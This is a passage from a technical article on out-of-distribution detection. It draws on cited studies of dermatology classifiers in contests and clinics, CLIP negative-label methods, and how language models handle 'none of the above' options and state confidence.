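The extra class was almost perfect, even though its negative examples came from none of the three test collections. But none of the negatives or test images showed an apple leaf, so the network only had to learn what apple leaves look like in general. It was never tested on an apple leaf with an unlisted disease, which a grower could easily photograph. The rarer classes that Shah removed from the original collection to simplify the task could have supplied a harder test.

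Medical classifiers face the same two problems, detecting the wrong kind of image and detecting an unlisted disease in the right kind of image. The second is harder, possibly much harder. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that separating photographs of the back of the eye from other images may be relatively straightforward, because clinics take these photographs with dedicated equipment under standard conditions.

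### Scars labelled as cancer

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) tested this harder problem in a 2019 public contest. Competitors trained their classifiers on 25,331 images of eight kinds of skin lesion, including moles, melanoma and two other cancers. Doctors took the images through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that reduces reflections from the skin. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that 2,047 of the 8,238 test images belonged to none of the eight classes. These images showed scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and other conditions. Competitors knew that such images would appear and had to put them in a ninth category.

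Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) found in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* that the 25 best entries put an average of 11% of the images of conditions they had not been trained on in the ninth category, the same as random guessing among nine categories. They labelled 47.1% of these images, or about 960 per entry, as cancer: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. Combalia and colleagues warn that acting on such labels would lead to many unnecessary biopsies. The entries labelled 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma, probably because both are usually pink.

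On average, about 1,820 of the 2,047 images received a known diagnosis. The analysis reports only the labels, so it doesn't show how many of these diagnoses were confident.

The winning entry did even worse on the ninth category. Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues trained its "unknown" class on 353 images from a web search, including healthy skin, warts and cysts (*Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*, 2020). According to Combalia and colleagues, the entry recognised 1.6% of the images in that category, or about 33. Gessert and colleagues calculate sensitivity differently and report 0.28%.

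The entry's "unknown" output was almost never the highest of the nine outputs, but it still separated images from classes it was not trained on from known ones with an AUROC of 77.5%. A separate, lower threshold for this output would have flagged more of the images from untrained classes, but it would also have rejected some known lesions.

Gessert and colleagues also tried giving the networks each patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion. The AUROC for the unknown class fell to 61.2%. The web images lacked this information, and the networks had apparently learned to associate missing data with unknown conditions.

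Combalia and colleagues also asked 18 dermatologists to classify images from the test set. The algorithms were more accurate than the dermatologists in most categories, but on conditions missing from the training data, the dermatologists were right only 26% of the time and the algorithms 6%.

### Learning from 68 rare conditions

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that diagnosed 26 common conditions from ordinary photographs, which medical assistants took at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Another 199 conditions had fewer than 100 cases each, too few to learn reliably, but together they made up about 20% of cases in the collection.

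Roy and colleagues trained the classifier on 68 of the rare conditions, tuned the method on another 66 and tested it on the remaining 65, so the test measured how well the classifier detected conditions absent from training and tuning. The test set included 1,192 cases of common conditions and 937 of the 65 held-out conditions.

| Method | Rare conditions in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0 | 72.1% |
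| Mahalanobis score | 0 | 68.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 68 | 72.9% |
| One reject class | 68 | 75.6% |
| One output per rare condition | 68 | 79.4% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 68 | 83.0% |

The method in the fifth row gives each rare training condition its own output and adds up their probabilities. A high total means the case is probably not one of the 26 common conditions. The loss has an extra term that rewards the network for giving a rare case a high total, even if the probability goes to the wrong rare condition. This helps with unseen conditions, which have no output of their own. The method in the last row combines five such networks, pretrained in two different ways.

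Training on more rare conditions raised the AUROC from 73.1% with 17 conditions to 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with 68. Roy and colleagues see no sign that the improvement has stopped, but the last two increases were only 1.3 and 0.7 points. Some of the conditions had only one case in the whole collection, so no clinic could hope to gather examples of everything its patients might have.

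With softmax confidence, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% was 81.3%. Roy and colleagues don't define the positives either. If they are the common cases, as is usual, a threshold that accepts 95% of them also accepts about 760 of the 937 unseen cases. The classifier gave each of those 760 a common diagnosis with confidence at or above the threshold, which is the closest either dermatology study comes to counting confident wrong diagnoses. The ensemble reduced the number to about 575.

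### Classifiers used on patients

Escalé-Besa, Yélamos and colleagues tested Autoderm, a commercial system, in general practices in Catalonia (*Exploring the potential of artificial intelligence in improving skin lesion diagnosis*, 2023). Autoderm ranks the five most likely diagnoses from a list of 44, which supposedly covers 90% of skin consultations. Of 100 consecutive patients, 18 had a condition that was not on the list, such as scabies or a common form of eczema on the hands and feet. Because the study included only 100 patients, the true share could be from about 12% to 27%.

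Autoderm could not suggest the right diagnosis for the 18 patients whose conditions were not on its list. Its first choice was right for 39 patients, which is 39% of all patients but 48% of those with a listed condition. The general practitioners were right 64% of the time. They made their diagnoses before seeing Autoderm's suggestions, so the study measures accuracy in realistic conditions but doesn't show whether a wrong suggestion would have misled them.

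*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports on the routine use of DERM, a system that assesses suspicious skin lesions, at two hospital trusts in England's National Health Service from July 2021 to October 2022. Some of the authors work for DERM's manufacturer, Skin Analytics. DERM can suggest one of three kinds of skin cancer, one of three precancerous or atypical conditions, or "benign".

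The hospitals found 19 rare skin cancers among the lesions. DERM labelled 16 of them as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma. Those labels were wrong, but they sent the patients to a specialist, as the correct diagnosis would have done. DERM reports the most dangerous condition whose threshold a lesion crosses, even if another diagnosis is more probable. This makes such referrals more likely, but it also causes many unnecessary ones. DERM's first version referred more than half of the benign lesions, and the second referred between 27% and 30%.

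DERM labelled the other three rare cancers as benign. Two were melanomas under the skin with no visible change on the surface, and reviewers later judged them unsuitable for the service. The third was a lymphoma that was visible on the skin. As a safeguard, a dermatologist checked every patient DERM classified as suitable for discharge.

Nineteen cases are too few for a reliable detection rate, and they exclude patients whom DERM never assessed. DERM assessed 10,925 of 14,500 cases, and a published commentary on *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* criticizes the study for giving no breakdown of the rest, which may have included many of the unclear cases. *Response*, the original researchers' reply, says that DERM has continued to meet its targets on about 30,000 lesions at 11 sites, but those targets cover only conditions on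 DERM's list.

Newer studies of products on the market have not filled this gap. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, from January 2026, found that four applications were right 22.1% of the time on average, but it doesn't separate errors on unlisted conditions from other errors.

### Scores that leave out the difficult cases

A developer can ignore unlisted conditions and still report good results, because accuracy is usually measured on a test set that contains only the listed ones. The 2026 study *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* used the ISIC 2019 test images but removed all 2,047 that belonged to the unknown class, because its classifier had only eight outputs. If a classifier is right on 80% of the other 6,191 images and never recognises an unknown one, its accuracy on the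 whole test set is 60%.

Studies can also make a classifier look more useful than it is by leaving out the images it rejects. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, a systematic review from 2020, found that most studies excluded images the apps had failed to assess. The excluded share ranged from 1.6% to 45.2%. An app may be accurate on the images it accepts and still give no answer for nearly half of those it receives.

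### A clinic where 2% of cases are unlisted

Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 patients, and 200 of them have a condition that isn't on the classifier's list. The clinic uses a detector with an AUROC of 83%, the best result in Roy and colleagues' study. We assume the detector's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for listed and unlisted conditions. This assumption nearly reproduces the ensemble's false positive rate.

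Each rejected patient sees a dermatologist, which carries a penalty of 1. Each unlisted condition that the detector misses carries a penalty of 10 or 50, depending on how serious the consequences are. For simplicity, we ignore cases where the classifier mistakes one listed condition for another.

| Listed patients rejected | Unlisted conditions caught | Unlisted conditions missed | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
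|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 98 (1%) | 33 | 167 | 1,801 | 8,481 |
| 490 (5%) | 77 | 123 | 1,797 | 6,717 |
| 1,960 (20%) | 139 | 61 | 2,709 | 5,149 |
| 4,900 (50%) | 182 | 18 | 5,262 | 5,982 |

If the penalty for a miss is 10, the best threshold in the table lowers the total penalty by only about a tenth compared with having no detector. If the penalty is 50, the best threshold rejects a fifth of the patients with listed conditions and still misses 61 unlisted conditions. At that threshold, 93% of the rejected patients have a listed condition, so staff may come to regard rejections as false alarms.

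As the classifier catches more unlisted conditions, it also rejects more listed patients for each additional one. Moving from the 5% threshold to the 20% threshold catches another 62 unlisted conditions but rejects another 1,470 listed patients, or about 24 for each condition. Vasconcelos's digit reader had the same trade-off between rejecting letters and reading digits, but its test included far more letters than digits.

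The best threshold depends on how common unlisted conditions are, and test sets often overrepresent them. Roy and colleagues assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong diagnosis and 0.5 to rejecting a common condition. The total penalty was lowest when the ensemble caught 92% of the unseen conditions, but unseen conditions made up 44% of the test cases. In the clinic above, catching 92% would mean rejecting about 5,100 patients with listed conditions to find 184 with unlisted ones.

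### The same threshold at another hospital

A threshold can also stop working when the classifier moves to another site. In the example, suppose a different camera shifts every image's score half a standard deviation toward "familiar". The 5% threshold then catches only 43 unlisted conditions instead of 77. The clinic would see fewer rejections, which might look like an improvement. If the scores shift the other way, the detector rejects about 1,240 patients with listed conditions instead of 490.

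DERM used fixed thresholds at both hospital trusts. Its first version correctly cleared 49.4% of benign lesions in Birmingham but 40.7% in West Suffolk. It detected at least 96% of cancers at both, so the difference affected specialists' workload more than safety.

Other differences between sites have been larger. The most accurate ISIC entry scored 82.0% on images from Vienna and 58.8% on images from Barcelona, which the organisers had chosen to reflect clinical practice more closely. On images from one source within the Vienna collection, the 25 best entries recognised 99% of the moles and none of the melanomas. Combalia and colleagues attribute such differences to the different mix of diagnoses from each source, which suggests that the entries had partly learned to recognise where an image came from. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* reports that the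 AUROC in lung imaging commonly falls by 5 to 10 points between centres.

A hospital can use its own patients with listed conditions to check how often a threshold wrongly flags them. It will usually have too few patients with unlisted conditions to check how often the threshold catches those. If 2% of patients have an unlisted condition, the hospital needs about 5,000 patients with confirmed diagnoses to find 100 such cases.

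### Intended use and the duty to monitor

Regulators deal with unfamiliar inputs mainly through a device's intended use, which specifies the patients and tasks it is for. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist*, a 2026 review for heart specialists, explains that clearance establishes basic safety only for that use. Using a tool on other patients or data changes the risk, and the physician remains responsible for using it appropriately.

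DERM's intended use excludes patients under 18, rashes, infections, lesions wider than 15 millimetres, and lesions under a nail or covered by hair, a tattoo or a scar. The photographer or healthcare assistant who takes the picture has to apply these rules. They can easily see a tattoo, but nobody can exclude a rare cancer in advance, because the patient has not yet been diagnosed.

Independent scrutiny before sale also varies. DERM passed an outside assessment in 2022 to become a Class IIa device in the United Kingdom. Autoderm was a Class I device in Europe, and *Recent Advances in AI-Driven Mobile Health Enhancing Healthcare* cites a 2021 warning that makers of Class I apps certify their own products. In the United States, many devices reach the market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues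 that this standard does not predict how well a device works in practice.

British and American regulators require makers to monitor their devices after they go on sale. According to Thomas and colleagues, the regulators don't specify which data to collect, how often to collect them or how to analyse them. A maker could therefore monitor accuracy on listed conditions without counting the unlisted ones.

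*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review, recommends that a system abstain or lower its confidence when a patient, drug or setting differs materially from those in its training data. This recommendation is not a regulatory requirement, and following it would take a detector that works on unlisted conditions.

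## Large pretrained image and language models used as classifiers

Designers often fine-tune a model pretrained on images or text from across the internet, giving it one output per class and training it further on labelled examples. If the classes are cat and dog, the fine-tuned model has no output for penguins, like a network trained from scratch, even though its pretraining data almost certainly included them.

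Pretraining doesn't make image classifiers less confident on familiar images. *ADS-C*, a July 2026 study, found a median confidence above 99.999% on CIFAR-10. It also measured a pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, which had a median confidence of 99.96%, compared with 99.4% for a network trained from scratch on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. *ADS-C* concludes that confidence depends on the quality of the model and not on the number of classes, but the two networks also differed in design and training images.

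Despite these medians, the two highest logits were less than 1 apart for 9.4% of the Tiny-ImageNet images, so the leading class was less than 2.7 times as probable as the next. The study tested only images of known classes, for which high confidence is often justified.

### Choosing between captions

CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning because each class is given as a written caption. As *NegRefine* (2025) explains, an image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for a caption such as "This is a dog". CLIP is trained on a large collection of captioned images so that matching images and captions get similar numbers. To classify an image, a designer writes one caption per class, and CLIP measures how similar the image is to each caption on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

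Softmax turns the similarities into probabilities after dividing them by a temperature. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, use a temperature of 0.01, which makes every difference 100 times as large. (Their printed formula multiplies by the temperature, which would leave all the captions nearly tied.) With invented similarities for a photograph of a penguin, the result depends heavily on the list:

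| Caption | Similarity | Probability with two captions | Probability with three captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is a cat | 0.21 | 99.3% | 0.01% |
| This is a dog | 0.16 | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| This is a penguin | 0.30 | | 99.99% |

CLIP's encoders match the photograph to "penguin" better than to anything else, but "penguin" isn't one of the two captions, so that match isn't used in the calculation. The confident answer "cat" comes entirely from leaving "penguin" off the list, not from missing training data. Softmax again doesn't account for both similarities being low.

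A designer could instead reject any image that doesn't match a known caption well enough. This is called zero-shot detection because it needs only the names of the known classes, not images of them. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), Fort and colleagues proposed it in 2021. MCM, an early method that Peng and colleagues use for comparison, scores an image by how well it matches the closest known caption.

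### Adding thousands of unrelated labels

Because CLIP accepts any caption, a designer can also add labels for things that are not on the list. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced a method called NegLabel, which takes thousands of words from a dictionary-like database and prefers those least similar to the known classes. The score is the share of softmax probability that goes to the known labels:

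score = K / (K + N)

Here K is the sum of exp(similarity / temperature) over the known labels, and N is the same sum over the added ones. If the added labels include "seabird", with a similarity of 0.27 to the penguin photograph, the score is at most 0.25%, and the detector can reject the image even if "penguin" isn't among the added labels.

With so many added labels, one of them may match a familiar photograph by chance. NegLabel therefore splits the added labels into groups, computes a score with each group and averages the scores. Suppose one added label matches a photograph of a dog exactly as well as "dog" does, and all other matches are negligible. The score would be 50% with a single group but 99.5% with 100 groups, because the label lowers the score of only one group.

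Peng and colleagues tested these methods with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known labels. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that were accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Nature | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, fine-tuned CLIP | 58.4% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 71.9% | 69.6% |
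| MCM | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| Peng and colleagues | 1.8% | 16.9% | 32.1% | 38.7% | 22.4% |

With the added labels, few nature photographs passed, but about two fifths of the textures still did. The results also depend on which words are added. When Peng and colleagues replaced NegLabel's database with a list of common English words, the share of nature photographs that passed rose from 1.9% to 65.4%. The list probably included too few names of species.

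Added words can also be too close in meaning to the known classes. Ding (2024) warns in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* that raw word lists often contain synonyms of those classes. If "dog" is a known class and "hound" is an added label, the detector may reject images of dogs. NegLabel avoids words that CLIP's text encoder places near a known class, but Peng and colleagues point out that this distance may not reflect meaning. Their method estimates how much of the word list overlaps with the known classes and corrects the score for that overlap, which lowered the average share of accepted images by three percentage points.

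Unusual pictures of known classes also cause errors. When the familiar data was ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong, NegLabel accepted 43.2% of the unfamiliar images and MCM accepted 80.9%. These tests also involve fairly obvious differences, such as between an object and a texture. Adding "raven" to a list that contains "crow" helps only if the image encoder can tell the two birds apart.

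### Requests that match none of 150 intents

Language models can also classify by choosing from a written list. A voice assistant, for example, has to match each request to an "intent", such as checking a bank balance. Larson and colleagues published a test called CLINC150 in 2019 to measure what happens when no intent fits. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes the usual test set as 4,500 requests that match one of 150 intents and 1,000 that match none.

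*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares Claude Haiku 4.5 with RoBERTa, an older pretrained language model. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on CLINC150's training examples, some of them out of scope, while Claude Haiku 4.5 received only the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope". *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports the same test on Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability for each option and writes no text. Jev also had an out-of-scope option and no training examples.

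| Model | Listed intents: correct | Out-of-scope requests: caught | "Out of scope" answers: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 58.1% | about 98% |
| Jev | 92.1% | 77.6% | 94.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% | about 84% |

The two approximate figures follow from other scores that Rodrigues and Vas report. The same scores imply that Claude rejected about 160 valid requests and RoBERTa only about 10. Claude's advantage may therefore come partly from rejecting requests more readily, and neither study compared the models at the same rate of false rejections. RoBERTa still assigned 42% of the out-of-scope requests to an intent, even though its training had included such requests.

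Rodrigues and Vas also trained RoBERTa on 75 of the intents and tested it on the other 75. It scored 0% because it had no outputs for them. Claude scored 93.9% when given the list of new intents. A language model can switch to a new list without retraining, but someone still has to write a list that covers the requests.

### Deleting the right answer

CLINC150's out-of-scope requests don't have to resemble any listed intent. Removing the right answer from a list creates a harder test, because some of the remaining options may be similar to it. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) did this with bank customers' questions and a list of 77 intents. GPT-4 chose the right intent 69% of the time when it was available. When that intent was removed, GPT-4 chose an added "none-of-them" option only 1.8% of the time. In the same kind of test on children's reading questions with four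 possible answers, it chose "none-of-them" 80% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

Models released in 2026 show a difference similar to GPT-4's. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions, three models built to choose from lists. Munot gave them lists that contained no correct option, with and without "none of the above" as a choice. The ranges cover all three models.

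| Options in the list | Mean confidence without "none of the above" | Chose "none of the above" when offered |
|---|---|---|
| Random software tools | 74–79% | 93–98% |
| Random text passages | 49–71% | 100% |
| Passages related to the question | 61–67% | 79–88% |
| Articles of a human rights convention | 83–87% | 7–37% |

When the list included an option for rejecting the others, the models almost always chose it if the others were random. Without that option, they put most of the probability on one answer in nearly every test. They did worst on the last task, which asks which articles a court found that a state had violated, but uses cases with no violation. Their confidence was 83% to 87%, whereas an even split over the ten articles would give 10%. This task also requires legal judgment, so some of the errors are ordinary mistakes about the case.

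GPT-6 Luna Decisions can refuse a request. It refused 46% of the lists of random options and 4% of most other kinds of list, so refusal works as a partial "none of the above". But the refusals come without a reason, and some of the refused lists contained a correct answer.

Models that process video have the same difficulty. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, removed the right answer from questions about videos and gave 11 models no hint that it might be missing. On the larger of two tests, the models detected the missing answer at most 2.4% of the time, and seven had a rate of 0.0%. When "none of the above" was an option, they chose it between 8% and 41% of the time and were about as confident as on the original questions. Showing the models more frames from each video made them more accurate on the original questions but less likely to detect that an answer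 was missing.

### What "none of the above" costs

A model given a "none of the above" option may not choose it even when it is correct. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on an exam-style benchmark after replacing the right answers with "none of the above". Scores fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. The drop was smallest in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer and then check whether it is listed. In subjects such as business ethics, it has to compare the options, and one of them will usually look best.

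Tam and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on such questions, using examples of right and wrong responses. Its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was correct but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a wrong option, so the model had partly learned to choose the phrase more often. Training image classifiers on negative examples had a similar drawback.

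Instructions can also help. Wang and colleagues asked two video models to check each option step by step before answering. One of them, Qwen3-VL, then chose "none of the above" 48% of the time instead of 17%, but its responses became more than 100 times as long and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by three points.

A medical test shows how much the wording of the options matters. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, gave Jev and GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, exam questions whose options were four medical answers, "none of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". One hundred questions were about an organ that doesn't exist. Jev chose a medical answer for 52 of them and GPT-6 Sol for 63. The study counts only "I don't know" as correct, which Jev chose 10 times and GPT-6 Sol 9 times. But "none of the above" is also a reasonable reply to these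 questions, and Jev chose it 38 times and GPT-6 Sol 28 times. Neither model had been told that some questions might have no answer. In earlier research that the study cites, such a warning raised GPT-4o's use of "I don't know" on questions like these from 4% to about half.

### Stated confidence and token probability

A language model can write its confidence as a number, such as "90%", or a program can read the probability the model gives to each possible next token, the unit of text it predicts. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that either measure can be well calibrated when the other is not, and that users normally see only the text.

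Deußer and colleagues read token probabilities by giving each option a letter, taking the probability of each letter as the next token, and rescaling these probabilities to add up to one. Like softmax in an image classifier, the rescaling divides all the probability among the listed options. Before rescaling, the probability on other tokens could in principle indicate that no option fits. But the instructions asked for only a letter, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B typically put 99.7% of its probability on the letters, so little was left to use as a signal.

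Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho recorded both kinds of confidence for the same answers from GPT-6 Sol, which they ran without step-by-step reasoning. AUROC here is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

| Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence: stated | Mean confidence: token | AUROC: stated | AUROC: token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult diagnoses | 79.2% | 88.9% | 96.4% | 72.8% | 67.0% |
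| Medical research abstracts | 76.6% | 90.6% | 98.1% | 78.6% | 56.0% |

Stated confidence was better on both sets, but other studies have found the opposite. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which measure is better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are identical. Stated confidence and token probability can also be combined. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averages the confidence values a model might state, weighting each by the probability of its digit tokens. If the first digit is "9" with 60% probability and "7" with 40%, and the second is always "5", the result is 87%. This raised AUROC by 4.7 points over token probability and 0.9 points over stated confidence.

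These comparisons mostly use lists that contain the right answer, where stated confidence can be very reliable. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), every answer GPT-6 Sol gave with at least 90% confidence was correct. On the exam with missing answers, however, GPT-6 Sol with reasoning switched on made 237 errors and stated at least 90% confidence in 180 of them. Only 59 of the 237 errors were on questions with a correct medical answer, and in another 30 it chose "none of the above" instead of "I don't know". So in at least 91 of the 180 high-confidence errors, it chose a medical answer when none was correct. Jev made more errors, 346, but stated at least 90% confidence in only 48 of them.

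Token probability isn't a reliable warning either. When Tam and colleagues replaced the right answer with "none of the above", GPT-4o-mini's probability for its chosen option fell by only three percentage points on average.

A model that has to choose between "true" and "false" may be uncertain without showing it. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, gave Jev statements along with enough information to calculate the exact probability that each was true, and found that Jev often overestimated it. Porcedda's explanation is that Jev also gives some probability to "uncertain", which is lost when only "true" and "false" are counted. For example, if Jev gives 40% to "true", 23.3% to "false" and 36.7% to "uncertain", removing "uncertain" and rescaling the rest raises "true" to 63.2%. Correcting for this brought Jev's answers closer to the exact probabilities, but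 Porcedda fitted the correction to the same questions used to test it, and other kinds of distortion could produce a similar pattern.

Asking about each option separately would avoid the rescaling, because a model could then give every option a low probability, like a digit reader with ten separate outputs. But language models tend to give the options probabilities that are too high. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated four answers to the same question one at a time. The ratings should have totaled about 100%, but the average totals ranged from 135% to 243% when the user proposed the answer, and from 198% to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own.
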